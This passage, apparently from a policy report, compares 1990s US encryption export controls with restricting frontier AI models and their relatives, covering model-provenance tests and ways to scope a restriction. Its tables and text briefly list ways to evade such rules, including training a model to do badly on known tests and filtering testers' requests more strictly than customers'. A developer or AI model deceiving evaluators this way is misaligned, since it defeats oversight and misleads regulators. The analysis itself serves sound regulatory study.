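Each extra bit doubles the time. On average an attacker finds the key halfway through, and the student needed only eight days.

| Key length | Time to try every key at 830,000 a second |
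|---|---|
| 40 bits | 15 days |
| 41 bits | 31 days |
| 56 bits | 2,750 years |
| 64 bits | 700,000 years |
| 128 bits | 1.3×10^25 years |

The National Research Council found no specific analysis behind the choice of 40 bits and thought it was probably a political compromise. Any fixed limit also becomes outdated as computers improve. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, used a purpose-built machine costing less than $250,000 to find a 56-bit key in 56 hours.

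Key length is easy to check, but it can overstate a product's strength. The council examined the manual of a British product whose algorithm used 56-bit keys. The product made its keys from passwords and ignored case, and the manual recommended at least six characters. Six letters or digits give 36^6, or about 2.2 billion, combinations, roughly as many as a 31-bit key. At 830,000 guesses a second, an attacker could try them all in 44 minutes. A rule based on the stated key length would have treated this product as far stronger than a sound 40-bit one.

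### Why the security agencies wanted broad controls

The NSA collects intelligence by intercepting foreign communications, and encryption can make what it intercepts unreadable. Senior intelligence officials accepted that this would become more common. According to the council, the controls were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption and to let the government monitor and influence commercial products. To get an export licence, companies had to explain how their products worked.

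This purpose gave the agencies a reason to include ordinary office software. Most people don't install a separate encryption program, but they will use encryption built into their browser or word processor. American companies made over half of the world's information technology sales, and a study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found no general-purpose foreign software with encryption. From the agencies' point of view, a popular word processor with strong encryption could hurt intelligence collection more than a specialist product that few people bought.

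Critics replied that strong encryption was already available abroad. By March 1996, Trusted Information Systems had counted 1,181 American and foreign encryption products in a survey, although the company had physical copies of only a small share of them. The National Research Council thought the controls had slowed the use of encryption, but that major powers built their own systems and didn't need American products. It was also hard to tell how much of the delay came from the controls, since few people used encryption inside the United States either.

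President Clinton's *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996) adopted the agencies' position on foreign competition, declaring that exports could harm national security even where comparable foreign products existed. That position is coherent if most people will use whatever comes with American software. But the order also declared that disclosing the facts about foreign availability to the public or a court would reveal secrets, so exporters had no way to test the claim of harm.

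### The move to the Commerce Department

In November 1996 Clinton moved all encryption to the Commerce Department's list, except products designed or adapted for military use. The White House's *Encryption Export Policy* (1996) gave as its main reasons the growing use of encryption to protect private data and the importance of the encryption market to the US economy. The Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1996) said the move "does not result in the decontrol of any of these items". Exporters still needed a licence for any country except Canada, unless their product qualified for an exception.

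The Bureau of Export Administration (later BIS) set out the exceptions in *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List to the Commerce Control List* (1996). The bureau could clear 40-bit mass-market software in seven days. For two years, it would also allow 56-bit products whose makers promised to develop "key recovery" products, which would let officials with legal authority read encrypted data without the user's knowledge. These companies had to submit a business plan and show that they were following it to renew their permission every six months.

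A company's promises about later products did not change how dangerous its current product was. The government used the exception as a bargaining tool, much as it later set conditions on Anthropic's future conduct when it withdrew the June 2026 letter. The bargain did not last. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* records that in 1998 the administration relaxed controls on 56-bit products generally and retreated from the key-recovery requirements.

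### The weak browsers sold abroad

The export limits led companies to make two editions of the same product. Netscape sold a boxed browser in the United States and Canada that supported 128-bit encryption. It limited its internet edition to 40 bits because anyone in the world could download it. Many Americans used the weaker edition because it was easier to get, so the export limits also weakened security at home.

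Banks abroad needed stronger encryption, and from 1997 the government allowed a compromise. Netscape and Microsoft built strong encryption into their export browsers but disabled it by default. The browser first used weak encryption to contact a website, which sent back a certificate, a digital document that proves the site's identity. If the certificate carried a special mark, the browser restarted the connection with 128-bit encryption. An authorised company issued these marks only to approved banks. FindLaw's *Summary of Encryption Policy Update* describes a later extension of this arrangement to online merchants in approved countries.

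These arrangements resemble the guarded versions and trusted-partner programmes that AI developers use. Like Fable 5, the export browser contained a capability that most users could not reach. Some users got around this restriction with Fortify, a free program that altered Netscape's export browser to use strong encryption with every website that supported it.

The bank arrangement was narrower than trusted access to a model because it covered only one type of transaction. A customer in Paris got strong encryption only while connected to an approved bank, and the browser went back to weak encryption for everything else. An organisation with access to Mythos 5 can use it for many different tasks, so officials have to trust the organisation and not just approve one use.

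The comparison also fails because the two cases differ in who bears the risk. A browser with weak encryption exposed its own user to eavesdroppers, while a guarded model mainly withholds help from people who might attack somebody else, although its filters can also block a security team trying to protect its own network.

### FREAK and Logjam

Websites kept accepting the old export modes long after the law stopped requiring them, so that old browsers could still connect. In March 2015 researchers published an attack called FREAK that exploited this. It worked as follows:

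1. A modern browser asks a website for a normal secure connection using RSA, a method whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring a large number.
2. An attacker positioned between them changes the request so that it asks for the old export version, which uses a 512-bit number.
3. The website sends the weak key, and because of a programming error the browser accepts it without having asked for it.
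4. The attacker factors the number and can then read or alter the traffic.

The 512-bit limit came from the export rules, which had restricted both key exchange and key length. By 2015, anyone could factor a 512-bit number in under eight hours with about $100 of rented computing.

Two months later another team published Logjam, a similar attack on a different method of exchanging keys, Diffie–Hellman. This time the weakness was in the protocol's design. Many websites shared the same 512-bit number, so after a week of calculation on that number, the researchers could break individual connections in about a minute. They estimated that this one calculation exposed 7% of the million most popular websites.

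The people at risk in 2015 included Americans whom the export limits were never meant to affect. The closest equivalent for an AI model would be an old access route that still ran it without its newer filters. That route would be dangerous because it would give attackers a strong capability, whereas the export limits left victims with weak encryption.

### Mass-market products and the Wassenaar Arrangement

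In December 1998 the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among governments to coordinate export controls, loosened some of their encryption rules and tightened others. The USIS Washington File's *U.S. Praises Encryption Controls Decision* (1998) reproduces a Commerce Department statement that members had removed controls on all encryption products at or below 56 bits. They had also extended controls to mass-market software above 64 bits, which the shared rules had not previously covered.

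The new mass-market note defined an exclusion by how a product reached its users. A product could qualify if the public could buy it from stock without restriction, customers could install it without much help, and they couldn't easily change its encryption. At first the exclusion covered only encryption of up to 64 bits. The Internet Architecture Board, which oversees internet standards, considered the change a tightening and deplored it in its *1998 Statements on Cryptography* (1998). The German government was more pleased, and its press release, translated in *German Government Declares Victory over US at Wassenaar*, emphasised that members had not adopted key recovery.

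An exclusion for widely sold products makes more sense as an admission that officials cannot control what millions of people can buy in a shop than as a way to stop dangerous things from spreading, since wide sale spreads them. That reasoning would be a poor guide for a popular hosted model like Fable 5, because Anthropic could switch it off for everyone at once.

### The liberalisation of 2000

By the end of the 1990s the licensing system was stopping few exports. In fiscal year 1999 the United States approved 1,517 of 1,749 licence applications for encryption items, returned 212 without a decision and denied 20. These figures leave out companies that never applied, but most of the government's effort seems to have gone into reviewing exports it was willing to allow.

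The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let companies export encryption of any key length to individuals, businesses and other non-government users almost everywhere, usually after a technical review. Companies could also export widely available "retail" products to foreign governments. Special permissions for banks, hospitals and online merchants became unnecessary because the general rule now covered them. The rule still excluded the seven countries the United States listed as supporting terrorism.

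Mass-market products with encryption keys longer than 64 bits still had to be exported under the retail provisions until Wassenaar members removed the 64-bit limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions and Clarifications to Encryption Controls in the Export Administration Regulations* (2002) then allowed exporters to ship these products to most destinations without a licence after a 30-day review.

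### Bernstein and published source code

The 2000 rule also freed most published source code. A programmer who didn't charge for commercial use of the code only had to email the bureau its web address, or send a copy, by the time of publication, and there was no review. Posting the code openly did not by itself count as knowingly exporting it to an embargoed country, even if someone there later downloaded it.

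Before this, the government had regulated code according to the medium it was stored on. The 1996 rule let people freely export a book of encryption source code but restricted the export of the same code on a diskette. Officials defended the difference by arguing that they controlled software because of what it could do, not because of any ideas it expressed.

Daniel Bernstein challenged that argument in *Bernstein v. United States*. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he had written an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish it. He sued in 1995. A federal judge held that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful restraint on publication. In May 1999 an appeals panel agreed, two to one, partly because cryptographers use source code to explain their ideas to each other.

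The full appeals court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government issued its new rule first. A judge dismissed the case in 2003 after the government said it did not intend to enforce the remaining requirements against Bernstein. The litigation may have influenced the rule, although the bureau said it was responding to open-source software development.

A developer of an open-weight model could try the same argument, but it would be harder to win. People write source code and can read it to learn how a method works. Nobody writes a model's weights by hand, and a reader can learn very little from a list of a trillion numbers. The argument would be stronger for the program that trains the model.

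### Why a refrigerator is not an encryption product

Manufacturers had begun putting encryption into many kinds of goods, so a definition based on the presence of encryption covered more products every year. In 2008 the United States exempted "ancillary" uses from review and reporting, but the products stayed on the encryption list. Wassenaar members agreed on a fuller solution in December 2009, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption Export Controls* (2010) put it into American law.

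This exclusion, called Note 4, removes a product from the encryption list if its primary function is not information security, computing, communications, networking or information storage, and if the product uses encryption only to support its primary function. The bureau's examples of qualifying products include games, household appliances, fire alarms, robots and software for scheduling patients. A video recorder qualifies, but a videoconferencing system does not, because its main purpose is communication.

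Note 4 removes a product from only one control category. An exporter must still check a camera with encryption against the rules for cameras, while a refrigerator probably falls under no other specific control. Limiting the exclusion to one category prevents an exclusion written for one danger from accidentally permitting another. The same approach would suit a model that poses no special cyber risk but might still help someone make a biological weapon.

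The primary-function test is less suitable for models. A refrigerator's encryption protects its own data, and the owner can't easily use it to run a secret communications network. The invented family's legal fine-tune also has a harmless primary function, but it keeps the flagship's hacking skills, and a user might be able to access them just by asking. The model's purpose would be good evidence of what people could do with it only if the hosting company blocked such requests.

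### When an updated product needs a new review

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)* sets out the current rules for encryption that remains controlled. License Exception ENC lets companies export without an individual licence, except to embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea. The requirements depend mainly on the type of product.

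| Type of product | What the company must do | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Most ordinary encryption products | Classify the product itself and report it by February 1 of the next year | Government and private users |
| Encryption chips, programming libraries, unusual algorithms and some network-analysis tools | Send BIS technical details and wait 30 days | Government and private users |
| High-capacity network equipment, custom encryption and network penetration tools | Send BIS technical details and wait 30 days | Mostly private users; many foreign government buyers outside allied countries need a licence |

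If BIS does not object within 30 days, the company may go ahead, though BIS can pause the 30-day period when it needs more information. Waiting periods are shorter or absent for most exports to close allies. Allowing exports by default prevents a slow review from holding up a harmless product indefinitely, but a dangerous product might get through because nobody examined it in time.

A company still may not use the exception for code-breaking products or network penetration tools if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use them on a computer system without the owner's authorisation.

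A reviewed product needs a new classification if its maker changes the encryption itself, for instance by switching algorithms, or changes a technical feature that affects the product's eligibility. Patches, new releases and name changes don't require one, nor do routine updates to encryption components if the product is otherwise the same. Suppose a company sells a device that connects offices over an encrypted network and handles 200 megabits a second. The company can rename the device without a new classification, but it needs one for a new version that handles 300 megabits a second, because that exceeds the 250-megabit threshold for high-capacity equipment.

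A company that lengthens the keys in an already classified product only has to notify the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Before exporting the new version, the company certifies that nothing else about the encryption has changed and gives BIS the original classification number and the new key length. Moving from 56 to 128 bits multiplies the number of possible keys by 2^72. That would have mattered a great deal in 1996, but it matters little now because the rules mostly depend on the product's type and its buyer.

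This works because engineers know which algorithm they replaced and can measure a device's speed. The amount of extra training is a much poorer guide to the effects of fine-tuning, so an exemption for "minor updates" to a restricted model would have to depend on tests of the updated model.

### The "specially designed" test

Export rules also have to cover parts, or people could easily evade a control on military aircraft by shipping the aircraft in pieces. But a control on every part would cover ordinary screws. The regulations address both problems with a general definition of "specially designed", which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Specially Designed FAQs* describe as having a "catch" and a "release".

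The catch is broad. It covers anything whose development gave it properties peculiarly responsible for a controlled level of performance or function. It also covers any part, accessory or software for use in or with a listed item. A part, accessory or piece of software then escapes if any one of six releases applies:

- The government has already classified it as something less strictly controlled.
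- It is a simple item such as a screw, washer, spring or wire. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* mention nut plates, a type of fastener.
- It has the same function and performance, and the same or equivalent form and fit, as a part in production for an item with little or no control.
- Its developer intended it for both controlled and ordinary items.
- Its developer intended it for general use, with no particular product in mind.
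- Its developer intended it only for items with little or no control.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Specially Designed Decision Tool Glossary* gives a paragraph on unnamed aircraft parts as an example of a "catch-all". A windscreen-wiper motor on a military transport aircraft falls under that paragraph because it is a part for use in a listed aircraft. The government has never classified the motor and it isn't a fastener, so the first two releases don't apply. But the manufacturer already makes the same motor for a civilian airliner, with the same function, performance and fit, so the third release applies and the motor is not "specially designed".

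Now suppose the manufacturer redesigns the motor to survive much harder manoeuvres and intends the new version only for the military aircraft. Because of that intention, and because the new motor no longer performs like the civilian one, none of the releases applies. The new motor is controlled even though it looks almost the same.

A rule like the third release might have freed OpenAI's Terra, if officials had accepted that it was no better at hacking than the already public GPT-5.5. The releases based on a developer's intentions are easier to apply, because a company can keep records of what it designed a product for. But those intentions reveal less about a model, because its abilities often go well beyond what its developer intended.

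### Why the narrowing worked

Measurable limits made compromise easier. The government could raise the limit gradually, from 40 bits to 56 and then to 64, without deciding whether encryption was good or bad, and companies could tell whether their products fell within it. But no key length ever separated the safe products from the dangerous ones, and the largest relaxation, in 2000, mostly replaced key length with criteria based on the buyer and the type of product.

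Foreign competition probably mattered more. In January 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration promised that American exporters would not suffer if the European Union freed trade in encryption among its members and certain other countries. The EU did so, and in October the United States eased its own rules to match. It did this even though Clinton's 1996 order had freed officials from any duty to consider foreign products.

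Industry had a strong reason to press for change, since about half of American information technology sales were to foreign customers. Companies could make a separate edition with weak encryption quite cheaply, but marketing and supporting two editions cost much more. Companies could also show that the controls were leaving ordinary Americans with weaker security. These pressures were all growing at once, so it isn't clear from the record how much each contributed.

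The security agencies also kept the controls they cared about most. Even after 2000, they could see technical details of many products before export, and sales of powerful equipment to foreign governments often needed a licence. Rules remained tighter for products that break encryption than for products that provide it. Models with expert hacking skills resemble the code-breaking products more than the browsers that officials spared, though the same skills can also help defenders find flaws before attackers do.

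## How can anyone tell which models are related?

A company that updates an encryption product can give officials the original's classification number, but AI models have no such number. Anyone enforcing a rule about related models has to establish the relationship from names, developers' records, the models' answers or their weights. Names are the easiest to check but the weakest evidence, and officials can't always get the weights, which are the strongest.

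### Names and hashes

On August 6, 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users new models called GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. Codex, the company's coding tool, and ChatGPT Work kept the July models, which have the same names. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) describes the new models as "distinct from" the old ones but distinguishes the versions only by month. If officials had restricted "GPT-5.6 Sol" in July, nobody could have been sure whether the order covered the August model. The confusion would have mattered little this time because OpenAI gave both versions the same risk ratings, but a later update might be more or less dangerous.

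One set of weights can also have two names, as with Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A rule that lists models by name therefore also needs at least a version and a release date. Even then, officials depend on the developer to tell them when the model behind a name changes.

Anyone who has a model's file can identify it with a cryptographic hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. The same file always produces the same number, and two different files have practically no chance of sharing one. An inspector can therefore confirm that a file on a server is the restricted model by comparing hashes, without running the model.

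Hash matching fails after any change to the file, because altering a single bit produces a completely different hash. In the invented family, the hashes of the compressed copy and the legal fine-tune would look unrelated to the flagship's. Even saving the same weights in another file format would change the hash. A list of restricted hashes therefore catches only exact copies. This sensitivity is useful for exclusions, though, because if officials test one fine-tune and clear it by its hash, nobody can use that clearance for an altered version.

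### What developers write down

Hugging Face, the main public repository for open-weight models, lets uploaders tag a model with the base model it was built from. Some uploaders omit the tag, and nobody routinely verifies the tags that exist. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) used the tags to trace the ancestry of about 152,000 models. It could link only about 40,000 of them (26%) to an identifiable training dataset, either their own or an ancestor's.

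Other records have similar gaps. About a third of the models on the site lack a model card, the page that describes a model, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) cites research that found no consistent tracking of versions or ancestry, even though developers derive a vast share of models from a small set of base architectures. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 1.82 million models in which 96% had at least one critical field missing or wrong, though those fields cover more than ancestry.

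Records of which model was used are even scarcer in finished products. Among the applications that Jewitt and colleagues linked to models with a full licence and copyright notice, only 5.75% kept the notice. Without it, customers may have no document that identifies the model, as happened with Composer 2 and its Chinese base model.

Where base-model tags exist, they seem mostly right. Ritch (2026), in *Spanner*, checked 101 of them against the models' weights and disagreed with two. Several other tags named a close relative of the likely parent. For example, eight models listed the finished version of a small Qwen model as their parent, but their weights were much closer to its base version. That mistake could matter if a ban covered only one member of the family, though not if it covered the whole family. A ban would also give people who upload models a reason to lie about ancestry that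 they mostly lack today.

*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) proposes that developers exchange signed, machine-readable statements of what they built each model from. Existing software formats are designed for products with a single parent, so they don't suit a model merged from several others. A signature would prove who made a statement but not that it was true. A signed statement would still give officials a specific claim to test and a person to hold responsible for it.

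### Comparing models' answers

Someone who can only send prompts to a model can still look for a resemblance to a suspected parent. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, did so in four steps:

1. Choose many short, random prompts that have no obvious next word.
2. Send them to the suspect model, the possible parent and several unrelated "control" models, and record the first token of each answer.
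3. Calculate how often the suspect agrees with the possible parent and with each control.
4. Report a match only if the suspect agrees significantly more often with the possible parent than with every control.

Suppose a suspect model's answers match the possible parent's on 52% of 1,000 prompts and the closest control's on 40%. If the two true rates were equal, chance would typically produce a gap of about two percentage points, so a gap of 12 points is strong evidence of unusual similarity.

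The researchers tried this test on more than 600 models. With 3,000 prompts, 90% to 95% of the matches it reported were correct, and it found 80% to 90% of the true derivatives. On the larger of two sets of models, going from 500 prompts to 2,000 raised the share of derivatives found from 56% to 77% but lowered the share of matches that were correct from 95% to 92%. The extra prompts revealed fainter similarities, some of which had causes other than derivation. For example, two medical models that different companies trained separately might give similar answers because they learned from similar texts.

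The choice of controls mattered much more. When the researchers used only four randomly chosen controls on that larger set, fewer than 10% of matches were correct. In a separate experiment, they checked for only one suspected parent, as officials would want to do after restricting a single flagship. Nearly all the matches were correct, but the test found about the same share of true derivatives as in the main experiment.

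Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Witness Overlap*, reran the test on 176 models. It identified 146 of 160 true derivatives and wrongly matched only one of 2,400 unrelated pairs. Even an error rate that low would add up if officials screened a whole repository. Suppose that 1,000 of a million models descend from a restricted flagship. At these rates the test would find about 912 of them, but it would also flag about 416 unrelated models:

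416 ÷ (912 + 416) ≈ 31%

If the unrelated models are harmless, false matches alone would lead to 31% over-inclusion, and each false match could cause a firm to lose its product. The true figure could be much higher or lower, because the estimate depends on a single observed error.

Newer methods need less from the suspect model or reveal more about its ancestry. *Stemma* (2026) needs only written answers from the suspect and treats one model under two deployment configurations as related, so it could in principle link a guarded version to its flagship. But it also needs the source model's probabilities for possible next tokens, which for a closed flagship would probably require the developer's help. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) describes a way to infer which model descends from which without seeing any weights, and tests it on 25 family trees. This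 method needs the probabilities that each model assigns to given texts, which many commercial services don't provide. Both Nikolić's test and *Stemma* assume that nobody has adapted the suspect to avoid detection.

### Comparing weights

A fine-tuned model keeps detailed traces of the weights it started from. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses these traces to test whether two models started from separate random weights.

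Each layer of a model contains thousands of hidden units, and each unit has its own row of weights. Developers start the rows at random, and ordinary training does not rearrange them. Unit 500 in one model therefore has no special connection to unit 500 in an unrelated model, but it usually still resembles unit 500 in a fine-tune. The test works as follows:

1. Take the same layer from both models and measure how similar each unit in one is to each unit in the other.
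2. Pair the units so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Measure how closely the pairing follows the original order.
4. Calculate a p-value, the probability that two unrelated models would match at least this well by chance.
5. Combine the p-values from all the layers.

For step 3, let h be the number of units in the layer and dᵢ the difference between the positions of the two units in pair i. The rank correlation is:

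r = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² ÷ (h(h² − 1))

The correlation r equals 1 if every unit pairs with its counterpart and is close to 0 if the pairing is random. In a layer with 11,000 units, random pairing would rarely move r more than 0.03 from zero, so even a correlation of 0.1 would be strong evidence of shared ancestry.

The researchers tested all 210 pairs of 21 models and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. The tester controls the rate of false matches by choosing a cut-off for the p-value. At a cut-off of 1%, the test wrongly flags about 1% of unrelated pairs, which would be about 20,000 false matches if officials compared one flagship with two million unrelated models. But the p-values for related pairs were often too small for the computer to store. Officials could therefore set the cut-off at one in a trillion and expect practically no false matches, while still catching relatives like those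 in the experiment.

Llemma, one of the related models, had received extra training equal to 37.5% of its ancestor's original training data, so even extensive retraining need not hide a model's origin. That amount is close to the 40% extra computation in the invented family's heavy fine-tune. The researchers also trained two models on the same data from different random weights, and the test did not identify them as related. Shared data is therefore much less of a problem for this test than for comparing answers, where it is a major source of error.

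This test requires both models to have the same architecture, and someone who deliberately disguises a copy can defeat it. Zhu and colleagues designed a second version for those cases. It recognised a fine-tuned model even after they retrained individual layers from scratch. Meta had made two small Llama models by cutting down a larger one, and the second version traced them to particular layers of that model. It has no mathematical guarantee on false matches, although its results for 141 unrelated pairs looked as expected.

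Ritch measures how far apart two models are, even if they differ in size or divide text into tokens differently. The distance runs from 0 for equivalent weights to about 1.571 for completely unrelated ones.

| Pair of models | Typical distance |
|---|---|
| Original and 8-bit copy | 0.020 |
| Original and fine-tune | 0.141 |
| Original and 4-bit copy | 0.258 |
| Original and model with extensive further training | 1.441 |
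| Original and cut-down model retrained by distillation | 1.565 |
| Teacher and distilled student | 1.568 |
| Unrelated models from different developers | 1.568 |

The compressed copy and the legal fine-tune would be easy to recognise by this measure. The heavy fine-tune would be harder, and the small sibling would look unrelated to the flagship. In a test with 83 known parents and children, the method found 98.8% of the pairs at a cut-off that wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated ones. Comparing 1,000 models with eight billion weights each would cost about $30 in computing, so a regulator could afford to check a large repository. Ritch mostly tested small models and did not test whether the method works when someone tries to hide a model's origin.

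Neither method shows which of two related models came first. If officials restrict a fine-tune because its maker added a dangerous skill, they need to know this to avoid also restricting the harmless model it came from as a "derivative". Li and colleagues work out which came first by comparing both with a third model from the same family. Two fine-tunes usually move away from their parent in unrelated directions. If both move the same distance at right angles, the three models form a triangle with an angle of 90° at the parent and 45° at each child. The model at the widest angle is therefore probably the parent.

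With one additional relative, this method identified the parent correctly in 95.3% of decisions about language models. It was less accurate (82.4%) at distinguishing a parent and child from two siblings. The researchers took the correct answers from Hugging Face's records, so errors there could have affected both figures.

### Why distillation is hard to prove

A student model trained from fresh weights has none of its teacher's weights, so Zhu and colleagues deliberately count the two as independent. Any proof from the models themselves that they are related has to come mainly from their behaviour, which can be only weakly similar.

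Ritch applied PhyloLM, an existing measure of how differently models answer, to seven teacher-student pairs. The median distance was 0.99, compared with 0.78 between unrelated models from the same developer. The students' base models had a median distance of 0.80 from the same teachers, so the measure gave no sign that distillation had brought the students closer. Seven pairs are too few for a firm conclusion, and the results varied widely, but an official who relied on this measure could easily have accused the wrong models.

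*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) tests for distillation by comparing the student with the same model before distillation. An outsider investigating a closed model would rarely have that earlier version. The paper also notes that most leading models may already have been distilled from one another, so a student may resemble one teacher because it was distilled from another. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) needs the student's weights but not the teacher's. In one version of the task, its method picks the most likely teacher from a list, so it would give a wrong answer if the real teacher weren't on the list.

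A developer can mark its model's answers in advance to make it easier to prove that another model was trained on them. In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026), the teacher model's answers carry a faint statistical pattern that a student model picks up when it trains on them. The developer can then test the student for the pattern, with a known upper limit on the rate of false accusations. This doesn't work for answers collected before the developer added the pattern.

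Account records can also be good evidence of who collected a model's answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The Hacker News (2026) put DeepSeek's share at over 150,000 exchanges and Moonshot's at over 3.4 million. Anthropic based the accusation on internet addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It said it had traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Such records don't establish which models the companies trained on the answers, or whether any model gained a dangerous ability as a result.

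### What a regulator could enforce

The table assumes that officials who have the suspect model's weights can also compare them with the restricted model's. If the restricted model is closed, its developer would have to supply the weights or run the comparison under supervision.

| What the rule covers | With access to weights | With queries only |
|---|---|---|
| One exact version | Yes, by hash | No, without the developer's records |
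| Every model made from the restricted weights | Yes in most cases, though heavy changes or disguise make it harder | Good enough to select suspects, too error-prone to prove descent |
| Descendants, but not parents or siblings | Often, if other family members are available | Experimental |
| Models distilled from the restricted one | Not reliably | Not reliably, unless the developer marked the answers in advance |

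Officials can therefore enforce a rule covering every model made from certain weights if the models are open-weight, because they can download the suspected models and compare them. If a hosted product's answers match those of a restricted model, officials could reasonably demand its weights or training records, but the match would be weak grounds for shutting the product down. Enforcing a rule on distilled models would depend mainly on training records, so an honest firm that kept poor records might be unable to show that its model was not distilled from a restricted one.

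## How could a restriction reach the dangerous relatives and spare the rest?

A government can decide which models a restriction covers by naming them, including a whole family, setting a limit on training compute, measuring what each model can do, or measuring what users can get from it with its safeguards in place. These methods lead to different mistakes, which are easy to count if we know how dangerous each model in the invented family is.

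In the table, each model has a score from 0 to 100 for how much it helps with cyberattacks, and a model that scores above 50 as deployed counts as dangerous. The guarded version and the legal fine-tune keep the flagship's hacking skill but score low as deployed, because filters block requests to use it. For simplicity, safeguards don't affect the other six scores.

| Model | Score as deployed | Score with safeguards off | Dangerous as deployed? |
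|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 80 | 80 | Yes |
| Guarded version | 15 | 80 | No |
| Compressed copy | 78 | 78 | Yes |
| Mid-size sibling | 55 | 55 | Yes |
| Small sibling | 25 | 25 | No |
| Hosted legal fine-tune | 12 | 79 | No |
| Heavy fine-tune | 85 | 85 | Yes |
| Previous generation | 40 | 40 | No |

### Counting each test's errors

Suppose officials name only the flagship and the guarded version, much as the Commerce Department named Mythos 5 and Fable 5. They catch one harmless model, the guarded version, and miss three dangerous ones: the compressed copy, the mid-size sibling and the heavy fine-tune. If they restrict the whole family, they catch every dangerous model but also four harmless ones.

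A limit of 10^26 operations that counts inherited compute catches the five models built on the flagship's weights. Two of those, the guarded version and the legal fine-tune, are harmless. The limit also misses the mid-size sibling, which is dangerous but took only 6×10^25 operations to train.

If officials measure capability with the safeguards off, they catch six models, including the same two harmless ones. If they test every model as deployed, they catch exactly the four dangerous ones. But if somebody finds a way around the filters, the guarded version and the legal fine-tune become dangerous too, and testing as deployed will have missed them.

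| Scope test | Models caught | Over-inclusion | Under-inclusion | Over-inclusion if safeguards fail | Under-inclusion if safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named models | 2 | 50% | 75% | 0% | 67% |
| Whole family | 8 | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Training compute | 5 | 40% | 25% | 0% | 17% |
| Measured capability | 6 | 33% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Capability with safeguards in place | 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |

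The two tests based on measurement give different results only for the guarded version and the legal fine-tune, so the choice between them depends on whether officials expect the safeguards to hold. Testing models as deployed also looks perfect partly because the example defines danger by the same score that officials measure. Real scores are less exact, and the mid-size sibling is only five points above the cut-off, so a test that underestimated its score by six points would leave it unrestricted.

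### Speed, cost, evasion and proof

Besides accuracy, officials have to consider that they may need to act before they can test anything, and that a developer may try to get around whichever test they choose.

| Scope test | Time to apply | Main cost | Easiest evasion | What officials must prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named models | Hours or days | Little for officials | Release a new version under another name | That a model is the named version |
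| Whole family | Days | Users lose harmless relatives | Hide where a model came from | That two models are related |
| Training compute | Can apply before training ends | Developers keep records | Distil, split the training or use more computing per answer | How much computing went into training |
| Measured capability | Weeks | Experts test every model | Train the model to do badly on known tests | What it can do without safeguards |
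| Capability with safeguards in place | Weeks, and again after each change | Repeated testing | Filter testers' requests more strictly than customers' | That customers get the safeguards officials tested |

Compute is the only measurement available before a model exists. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that people often discover what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it.

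A developer can also get more capability out of less training. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimate that reusing an existing model, for instance through distillation, can reduce the compute needed by a factor of up to about 10. If regulators multiplied the small sibling's 4×10^24 operations by ten to correct for this, the total would still be below 10^26.

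Using more computing on each answer makes a bigger difference. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normally efficient amount usually makes up for about 100 times less training. By that estimate, the small sibling could sometimes match a model trained with 4×10^26 operations, more than the flagship used. They caution that their figures come from experiments that weren't designed to measure these savings. Even so, testers need to decide how long a model may work on each problem, because a small model that looks safe after a minute might not look safe after a day.

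Pistillo and Villalobos also recommended that the United States count fine-tuning towards its threshold once the fine-tuning exceeds 15% of the original training compute, compared with one-third in the EU. They chose 15% because performance gains became statistically significant, at about 2%, when fine-tuning reached 14.4% of the original compute. In the invented family, the heavy fine-tune is well over the 15% cutoff at 40%, and the legal fine-tune is far below it at less than 0.01%. Like the EU's figure, this cutoff would not show whether a model had lost its safeguards.

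A fixed compute limit also becomes outdated quickly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the compute used for frontier models has doubled about every six months. If that continued, after 18 months a limit set at the compute used for today's strongest models would catch models trained with an eighth of the compute then used at the frontier. Compute is therefore most useful for deciding which models to test first. *Beyond Training* (2026) recommends it as a preliminary screen, and Toh and Jain would use tests of dangerous capabilities to decide most cases near the frontier.

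### How sure should officials be before restricting a relative?

Until the tests are finished, officials can only estimate whether a relative is dangerous. The rule from the earlier comparison of bans with reporting duties applies here too. If p is the probability of danger, B the benefit people lose when officials restrict a harmless model, and H the harm that follows when they spare a dangerous one, officials should restrict the model when:

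p > B ÷ (B + H)

If the harm would be nine times the lost benefit, officials should restrict any relative with more than a 10% chance of being dangerous. If the lost benefit would be three times the harm, they should restrict a relative only if that chance is above 75%.

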